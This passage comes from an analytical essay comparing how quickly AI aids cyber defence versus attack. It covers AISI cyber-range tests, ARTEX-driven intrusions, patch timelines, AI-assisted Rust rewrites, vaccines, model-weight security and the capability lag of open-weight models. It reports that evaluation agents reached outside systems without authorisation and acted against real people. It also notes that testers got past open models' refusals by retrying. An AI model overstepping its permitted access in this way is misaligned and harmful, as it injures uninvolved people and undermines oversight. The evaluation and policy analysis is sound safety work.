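The network in The Last Ones was small and vulnerable, with no security staff and without many of the defensive tools that companies use. The agent already had access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

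### How fast the attacking skills grew

AISI also calculates a cyber time horizon, which works like METR's 80% horizon but covers only security tasks. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over the years, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is low enough to reduce recent models' performance. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

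AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' results:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI put *d* at eight months. Anthropic said that month that its own evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Starting from 16 minutes, it would take a little over three years to reach eight hours at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

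Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any one earlier model changed AISI's estimate of 4.7 months only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0.

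These tasks test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses. AISI has no matching horizon for repairing them, so the curve can't show whether attack was catching up with defence.

### A better-protected network

AISI spent five months on its next major test, Zero Energy, which was much harder. It simulated a research company with stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left any route open. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

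AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

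The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was there to respond to its warnings. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one important Windows protection was off and that the network used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models could break in from outside.

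Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. His assessment seems fair, because many real companies have weaker security than Zero Energy, even if they also have staff watching for attacks.

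OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model with this ability existed almost three months before AISI announced the result. Test dates like these give only the latest date by which an ability had appeared.

### Attacks in the real world

By then, attackers were widely using less capable agents. In the summer of 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to tools for testing a network's security. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* dates the program's release to July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, gives August. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states had been using it against organisations around the world since at least August.

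Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The security company CrowdStrike said one Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

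Greig reports that the security company Censys found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, but attackers' panels on private networks wouldn't appear in the count. The developer took the program down in October, but other people had already copied it.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks also rose sharply in Britain. The NCSC noticed many more such attacks from September, and it received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Publicity probably explains some of the increase, because organisations that have just read about AI attacks are more likely to look for them. Evidence about particular attacks can also be thin. The prime minister said that AI appeared to have enabled a November attack on the Department for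 Work and Pensions, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that this was not a final forensic finding. In the United States, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused that month's outages at Microsoft, several banks and the aviation authority.

These attackers mostly did familiar things faster, and the persistence and cost of attacks also changed. The NCSC said they exploited weaknesses that weren't new, and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. People still set the agents' objectives, although ARTEX needed little supervision after that.

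Some AI agents attacked without any hostile person directing them. During evaluations between April and July 2026, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI reached outside organisations' systems without authorisation. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in its own cyber test had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this incident as one of several across the sector.

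### The dates side by side

Defence came first at every stage it has reached, but its lead was always less than a year.

| Stage | Defence | Offence | Defence's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | October 2024: Big Sleep finds a serious flaw in real software | September 2025: Claude does much of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign | 11 months |
| Repeatable use | March 2026: an ordinary business can turn on a service that finds flaws | May 2026: two models finish the 32-step attack in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts | 2 months |
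| Use at scale | May 2026: companies routinely patch their own code; not yet reached for open-source projects | September 2026: reports of AI-assisted attacks rise markedly | 4 months for companies' own code; none for open-source projects |

Each lead depends on what counts as a fair comparison. At the first stage, people helped on both sides, since Project Zero chose where Big Sleep should look and the spies approved Claude's main steps. If only an attack with no human help counts, the first demonstration was Mythos in April 2026, and defence led by 18 months. If defence must include repairing flaws as well as finding them, its first real successes came in mid-2025, a few months at most before the GTG-1002 campaign.

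The two-month lead at the second stage comes from comparing a service working on customers' real code with an attack on an undefended simulated network. If Zero Energy is a fairer match for a real company, repeatable attacks would date to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, or to December, when AISI announced the result. The lead would then be six or nine months, respectively.

At the third stage, the answer depends mainly on who has to make the repair. If S is May 2026 for a software company and A is September, its head start was four months. It could turn out longer, because A is supposed to be the date of an agent comparable to the best defensive systems, and the agents that criminals used in September were probably much weaker. A hospital that depends on volunteers' code had no head start over these attackers, who arrived before routine repairs did. Even a perfect flaw-finding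 service might not have saved many of the autumn's victims, because their attackers used known weaknesses.

So Drexler was right about the order for the services that have arrived, though these dates are for long-task agents, not the unified agent he most wanted to contain. Dai's view better fits the size of the services' lead over those agents. The table shows no lead long enough to give defenders the years of preparation they might have hoped for.

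### Why the dates move together

Both sides need to find flaws, so a model that is better at finding them helps both. An advance that brings S and A forward equally doesn't change the head start, as with the laboratory's model in the invented example.

The two dates can be close together, as they were for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, and by May it had flagged more than 23,000 possible flaws for open-source maintainers to fix. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that publicly recorded serious flaws for 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase can mean that software is getting safer, since most of these organisations were looking for flaws to fix.

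After finding a flaw, the defender has to write a repair and the attacker has to work out how to exploit it. The defender's head start shrinks if models improve more at exploitation than at repair. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, but even three months would be a significant jump.

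Mythos's improvement at finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI notes that earlier models were already good at it, and that funding may explain much of the rise in recorded flaws, because Anthropic had offered selected defenders up to $100 million in credits to use its models. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than those tools.

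This may explain why defence's lead fell from 11 months at the first stage to two months at the second. AI was useful for finding flaws before it was good at exploiting them, so defenders got some benefit early. When exploitation improved sharply in the spring of 2026, attackers made up much of that lead. The improvement helped defenders too, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also show maintainers that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is part of the reason Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

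### What attackers may have kept secret

The dates for offence are less certain than those for defence because spies want to hide a working attack agent, whereas companies want to publicize a repair service that works. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group was using Claude, and it can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. A government running a model on its own computers could have reached the first stage earlier without leaving a public sign. If one did so in January 2025, for example, defence's lead at that stage was three months instead of 11.

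Governments may have used AI for defence in secret as well. That would move the first defensive date earlier, but a fix for widely used software is hard to hide because every user has to install it. On balance, the table probably overstates defence's lead.

It is also unclear how well the best models would do against a skilled security team that was watching for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that AISI's results give no evidence that a model could evade such a team. In the FBI's experience, ARTEX's agents make so many attempts that they are likely to set off alarms, but they can finish before anyone has organised a response.

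## How long defenders would need

At every stage so far, AI has become useful to defenders less than a year before it became useful to attackers. Whether that lead was enough depends on the hardening time, D, which varies greatly with what defenders want to make safe. A web browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may keep the same scanner for 15 years. Drexler's full plan would need the cooperation of most of the world's governments.

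### From discovery to installation

A software fix protects users only after they install it. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, and by custom allows up to 90 days for the release of a fix before telling the public. If the maintainer takes all 90 days and a customer takes another six weeks to install the fix, that customer stays exposed for more than four months after the flaw was found.

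AI has made it much faster to find software flaws and write fixes, but organisations still take a long time to install those fixes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled these flaws in 2025. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

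Much of the trouble is the number of flaws to fix. The median organisation in Verizon's study faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes the records that the security company Qualys supplied for the study. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as one instance, and the number of instances linked to CISA's catalogue grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Staff closed more instances in 2025 than ever before, but 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% showed no sign of ever closing. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in showing that people can't keep up, but Verizon's figures support the same conclusion.

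Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a longer delay from another survey, with a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The surveys count different things, so averaging their results would be a mistake. On any of these measures, many machines stay exposed for months.

### How fast attackers move

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainer changed. In May 2026 a security team used Claude Code to do this with a fix for Drupal, a program that runs websites. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports that the team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch was published. A person had to help once when Claude got stuck. The team estimated that an expert without AI would have needed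 at least a couple of days.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch for it exists. Google's threat researchers found that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that they beat every patch by a week.

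The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, instead measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation. The average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). The dashboard also projects an average of one minute in 2027, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast, though individual cases are already close to it. Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw began 19 minutes after its disclosure in October, and Amazon had detected an attempt four days earlier.

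Most flaws are never attacked, which makes the defenders' job far more manageable. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google's count of flaws disclosed from January to August, of which researchers saw attackers use only 0.23%. Some attacks go unseen, so the true share is higher, but an organisation can remove most of its risk early if it patches the right few flaws first, and it has to choose them quickly. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week.

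CISA (2026) has tried to make American federal agencies work this way. Its June directive requires them to rank flaws by risk and fix the worst first, and cites faster AI-assisted attacks as one reason for the urgency. The deadline is three days for a flaw that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically, and can use to take full control of a machine exposed to the internet. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new schedule. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that a three-day deadline assumes a patch exists.

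### The last few machines

How long patching takes depends heavily on how complete it has to be. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an organisation patches half of its remaining exposed machines each month. The share still exposed after *t* months is (1/2)ᵗ, so getting down to a share *r* takes

log₂(1/*r*) months.

Patching 90% of the machines takes 3.3 months, and patching 99% takes 6.6. Every further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3 months.

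This assumes that somebody can patch every machine. In practice, some equipment has no update because its maker has gone out of business, or because the operator can't switch it off or change its software without having it certified again. If a share *f* of the machines can never be patched and the exposed share of the others halves every *h* days, the total share still exposed after *t* days is

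*r*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

A rough fit to Qualys's figures, with *f* at 9% and 35% of instances still open on day 28, gives an *h* of about 15 days. On that curve, organisations patch 90% of instances in about 100 days and never reach 99%. They start faster than in the invented example but then level off.

A single machine that can't be updated may be enough to let an intruder into a network. Operators can put old equipment behind extra barriers, but they have to replace it to protect it fully, and industrial control equipment commonly stays in service for well over a decade.

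Defenders can sometimes block an attack before they have a patch. SC Media recommends restricting access to the vulnerable part of a program, or switching it off, while staff test the permanent fix. That could reduce D for a known flaw to hours, as long as someone has the authority to act. But defenders can be slow to act even after they notice a problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports that when AI agents broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026, defenders detected the attack after 19 minutes but took another 19 hours to begin responding and nine more to contain it. Faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes of the roughly 28 hours.

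The number of new flaws disclosed each month also more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740. Defenders get a new batch to patch every month, and the times given above cover only one batch. To need fewer patches, they would have to replace the software in which people keep finding flaws.

### Rewriting software in safer languages

Many of the most serious flaws come from mistakes in handling memory, which languages such as C and C++ leave to the programmer. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of serious flaws in some of their largest products to memory errors. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors, either by refusing to compile the code or by stopping the program when one occurs.

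Governments have pushed slowly for the change. The White House urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages in February 2024. Later that year, CISA and the FBI asked companies whose software runs critical infrastructure to publish a memory-safety plan by the start of 2026. The request was voluntary and set no date for finishing the work. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate C into Rust automatically.

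Google's experience with Android suggests how long the ordinary route takes. Its engineers mostly left old code alone and wrote new code in safer languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, a large improvement that took five years even at one of the world's richest software companies.

AI could make replacement far quicker. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner and Claude moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, much as C does. Those lines made up most of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025.

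He first spent three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Other agents worked out which part of the program was responsible for each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the new code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At first nothing worked, so the agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors and, once the program ran, the failures in its test suite. Two days after the first full run of the tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

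Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, or 31 cents a line. He thought the same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Human rewrites often overrun badly because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one has to copy. In an example from The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite estimated at nine months takes 18 months with luck, and otherwise more than two years. A rewrite that takes 11 days mostly avoids this problem because the old program has little time to change.

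Writing the code took a much smaller share of the total time than a reader would guess from the headline. In early July, eight weeks after Sumner merged the new code, the Rust version of Bun was still available only as a test version. It was already in real use, though, because Anthropic had built it into Claude Code in June. Willison found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code in July and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

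Bun was also an unusually good candidate for translation. Its tests made about a million checks and were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. The person in charge had written the original. A regional bank's 30-year-old payment system may have few tests and nobody left who remembers why it works as it does. Before agents could safely translate it, somebody would have to work out what it is supposed to do.

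### Why a rewrite is not a proof

Passing a million checks shows only that a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to check. The Rust version of Bun introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed. In one, a single line both tested a condition and added a file to a list. Rust drops that kind of test from finished builds so that they run faster, so the program added the file in developers' own builds but not in the version users received.

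A faithful translation also keeps the original's mistakes. One counting error in Bun's Zig code survived the move to Rust, where it became easier to trigger. Rust stopped the program before it could write outside its memory, and a crash is much less useful to an attacker. But Rust doesn't prevent a website from showing one patient another's records, because that mistake isn't a memory error. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. Bun also still uses large libraries written in C and C++.

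Formal verification is much stronger. People write a precise mathematical description of what a program should do, then prove that the code does it for every possible input. Drexler's example was seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. People wrote the proof's roughly 200,000 lines by hand, and a computer checked them. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years.

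That is 300 verified lines per person-year. At the same rate, verifying a program the size of Bun would take about 1,800 person-years. This estimate is crude. It may be too high because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, or too low because proofs about larger programs are often harder per line. The team later estimated that verification costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for similar software.

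Defenders wouldn't need to verify everything, because a small verified kernel such as seL4 can keep an intruder who controls one program from reaching the others. In a DARPA programme that ran for about five years until 2017, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter partly around seL4. Professional attackers who started with control of one part of the software could not reach the flight controls. But every system has to be redesigned to benefit from such a kernel, and the proof rests on assumptions about the hardware. seL4's correctness proof didn't cover Spectre, a family of processor flaws revealed in 2018 that leak secrets through the timing of operations.

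AI could greatly shorten the proof-writing, because a computer can check every step without trusting whoever proposed it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes a system in which a specially trained language model proposes steps, other software repairs them, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. In the same paper, two general reasoning models failed on a representative theorem from seL4; they identified the subject but misused one of the project's standard proof methods. One theorem is weak evidence, and general models were reportedly scoring full marks at the maths Olympiad by July.

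People would still have to decide what the software should do. If a hospital's specification omits the rule that a nurse who changes wards loses access to her old patients' records, software can be proven to meet the specification and still let her keep that access. An AI system can draft a specification and ask about gaps, but the hospital has to answer. Getting those answers could become the slow part once proofs are easy to produce.

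### Vaccines, masks and model weights

Some dangerous agents would attack people instead of computers, and defences against a new disease need laboratories and factories. Britain authorised the first fully trialled COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Meeting that target depends on years of earlier work on related viruses, and no one has yet met it in a pandemic.

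Better design tools would have saved very little of those 326 days. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the genome. Most of the remaining time went into testing, where volunteers have to develop immunity and researchers have to wait until enough of the unvaccinated group fall ill. AI might help by choosing trial sites, predicting which designs will fail or preparing documents for regulators, but it can't make the immune system respond much faster.

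An authorised vaccine also has to reach people. About half the world's population had completed a first course by early 2022, some 13 months after the British authorisation and two years after the genome was published. If scientists had met the 100-day target and the rollout had still taken 13 months, the total would have been about 16 months. Richer countries reached half their population sooner, and some people refused the vaccine.

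Protective equipment doesn't need a trial for each new disease, so a stockpile can cut the wait to delivery time. Without one, the wait depends on how fast manufacturers can produce the equipment. In 2020, a new machine for making the filter material in medical masks took about half a year to build and install. 3M, a leading American producer, needed most of that year to roughly quadruple its American output of respirators, even though it had kept spare capacity for an emergency. AI could design a better mask, but people would still have to manufacture billions of them.

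Defenders may also want to protect the AI models themselves, since a stolen model ends the diffusion lag at once. RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. The first stops amateurs, the second stops professionals who try many targets, and the third stops criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. The fourth should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should withstand their highest-priority operations. RAND imagined such a high-priority operation as around a thousand skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

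RAND's researchers did not think any laboratory could reach the fifth security level with existing technology. Reaching it would take years of development and help from national security agencies. AI can search a laboratory's code for weaknesses, but the work also includes new hardware, isolated buildings and checks on staff. The laboratory has to finish before a hostile state tries to steal its model weights, because improving security after a theft would not recover them.

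### Drexler's full programme

Drexler's four measures include continuing surveillance of the physical world and enough physical security to stop whatever the surveillance finds. Existing projects of this kind cover far less and have taken decades. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, provided for a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. About nine-tenths of it was operating 25 years later, and the treaty had still not come into force. The network only has to detect nuclear explosions, which are loud and rare, whereas Drexler's system would have to limit everything an untrustworthy group could physically do.

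He has reason to hope that defenders would need less time, because a world with superintelligent-level services could put enormous resources into defence and use the same services to design and run the factories. If machines can make more machines with little human labour, a network that now takes 25 years to build might take two. His simulated contests between attackers and defenders would also run at computer speed, so defenders could use them to examine far more threats than any human planning staff could.

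But nobody has a sound estimate of D for this programme, because nobody knows what finishing it would involve. Drexler writes that a thorough search for threats would call for a good approximation to "technological completion", at least in design. The term is Bostrom's, and here it means knowing roughly which technologies are possible, including weapons. Defenders wouldn't know how much equipment they needed until they had learned from the contests what to defend against, and the factories that would produce it don't exist.

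The need for consent makes the estimate even less certain. Governments would have to let others observe their laboratories and armed forces, or trust a shared system to do it, and citizens would have to accept a great deal of monitoring. AI advisers might find terms that everyone prefers to having no agreement, but they might also advise a government to refuse. Unlike a delay in building a factory, which usually ends, a country's refusal to allow inspection could last indefinitely, so engineering estimates can't set an upper limit on D.

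### What AI can shorten

AI can speed up work that happens on a computer and has a quick, reliable test, such as finding flaws, writing patches, translating old code, constructing proofs and designing vaccines. It helps less when people have to wait for a trial to finish, a supplier to deliver, a regulator to approve or a neighbour to agree. Organisations can shorten some of these waits by changing their rules, but they would still have to wait for any machine that hasn't been built. A hospital that trusts its tests and backups, for example, could install urgent patches automatically and avoid weeks of approvals, although it would have to accept an occasional bad patch.

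Suppose that AI can do a third of the 18-month job in the invented example ten times as fast. Those six months shrink to about 18 days, but the job still takes 12.6 months. Making the AI another ten times faster saves only 16 more days.

The times below are rough judgements based on this evidence, measured from when a suitable tool or service exists. The four-month head start that software companies had in 2026 would be long enough for the first two rows and perhaps the third.

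| Goal | Rough D | Steps AI can shorten | Steps that set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known flaw temporarily | Hours to days | Detecting the flaw, writing the block | Someone with authority to act |
| Patch 90% of machines against a known flaw | 2–4 months after the patch | Choosing what to patch first, testing | Approvals and maintenance windows |
| Rewrite one well-tested program in a safer language | 2–6 months | Translation, review, fixing errors | Trial use |
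| Replace equipment that nobody can update | 10 years or more at normal rates | Planning the replacement | Procurement, certification and installation |
| Move most critical software to safer languages | Probably 5 years or more | Translation and test-writing | Establishing what old systems must do |
| Rebuild an important system around a verified core | Several years | Proofs and much of the new code | Specifications and redesign |
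| Supply protective equipment without a stockpile | 6–12 months | Design and logistics | Machinery and factories |
| Vaccinate half the world against a new disease | About 16 months if the 100-day target holds; 2 years for COVID-19 | Vaccine design, paperwork | Trials, manufacture and consent |
| Secure model weights against the most capable states | Several years | Code review and monitoring | New hardware, buildings and vetting |
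| Complete Drexler's worldwide programme | No sound estimate | Simulated contests and system design | Construction and consent between states |

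## How fast open weights and falling costs spread the same abilities

Some of defenders' jobs take hours, and others take more than ten years. The time they now have against outsiders depends mostly on the diffusion lag, because building an agent from a capable model takes a few weeks at most. In the invented example, that lag was 16 months. Real lags have been much shorter, mainly because some developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as good as the best closed models, whose weights are kept private.

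### What a developer gives up

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model on a private machine, where nobody else can see what it is doing.

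Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by trying again a few times. The safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from developing exploits or helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

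Publishing a model's weights also ends any period in which people have the services without the agents. A laboratory could sell its model only as a translator and a code checker, and never build an agent from it. But once a comparable model is available for download, anyone can use free software to run it as an agent the same day.

### Measuring the lag

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the best models, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

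The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores have a margin of error, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, a test that favors open models. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

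Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method and newer data. For each open model, he counted the days between the release of its weights and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a single index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These release-day figures show the lag at its shortest, because it grows each day that passes without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

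Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI says these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an online post by people who run a private benchmark, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four-month gap could be nearly eight months. The post also says that private tests can understate the abilities of Chinese models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

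Closed models benefit from tuning to benchmarks too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning of this kind standard across the industry, and describes many companies buying training data for benchmarks where they are behind. It still judges that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably narrower than the leading closed models. That would matter less to a criminal who only wants to break into networks than to a business that wants help with many kinds of work.

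### The lag in hacking

AISI tested two open models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

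AISI considers the result from simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

But the closed models in these comparisons all came before the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models seem to be taking longer to reproduce that jump. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) One test used 41 flaws from the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack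 ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 was only three months behind on Raschka's general index.

If the lag AISI reported had held, an open model would have matched Mythos between August and November. Moonshot's figures can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro did, because they come from an internal benchmark.

Two developers have tried to hold back hacking ability. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights over cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company had checked these results, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Filtering may be harder to reverse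 than refusal training because someone has to teach the model what it never learned, but anyone with the weights and suitable data can try.

### Whether open models will fall further behind

In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, estimated that Chinese models, which until recently lagged by three to six months, could fall nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American labs were making their models harder to copy.

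Scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, fit this account. Earlier in the year, its index scored GLM-5.3 at 60 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. The company then rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Better closed models explain some of the wider gap, and the new test, which is harder to game, may explain some of the rest.

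The nine-month estimate covers only Chinese developers, though. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and by Raschka's count it was 175 days behind the leading closed models. Even if Chinese laboratories fell nine months behind, outsiders could still download an American model about six months behind, as long as companies like Amazon kept publishing weights. Nvidia and Reflection, another American developer, released open models in October, and the French company Mistral did so in November.

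| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of spring and summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December 2026 |
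| Tom's Hardware | Possible future lag of Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

### Models that fit on one graphics card

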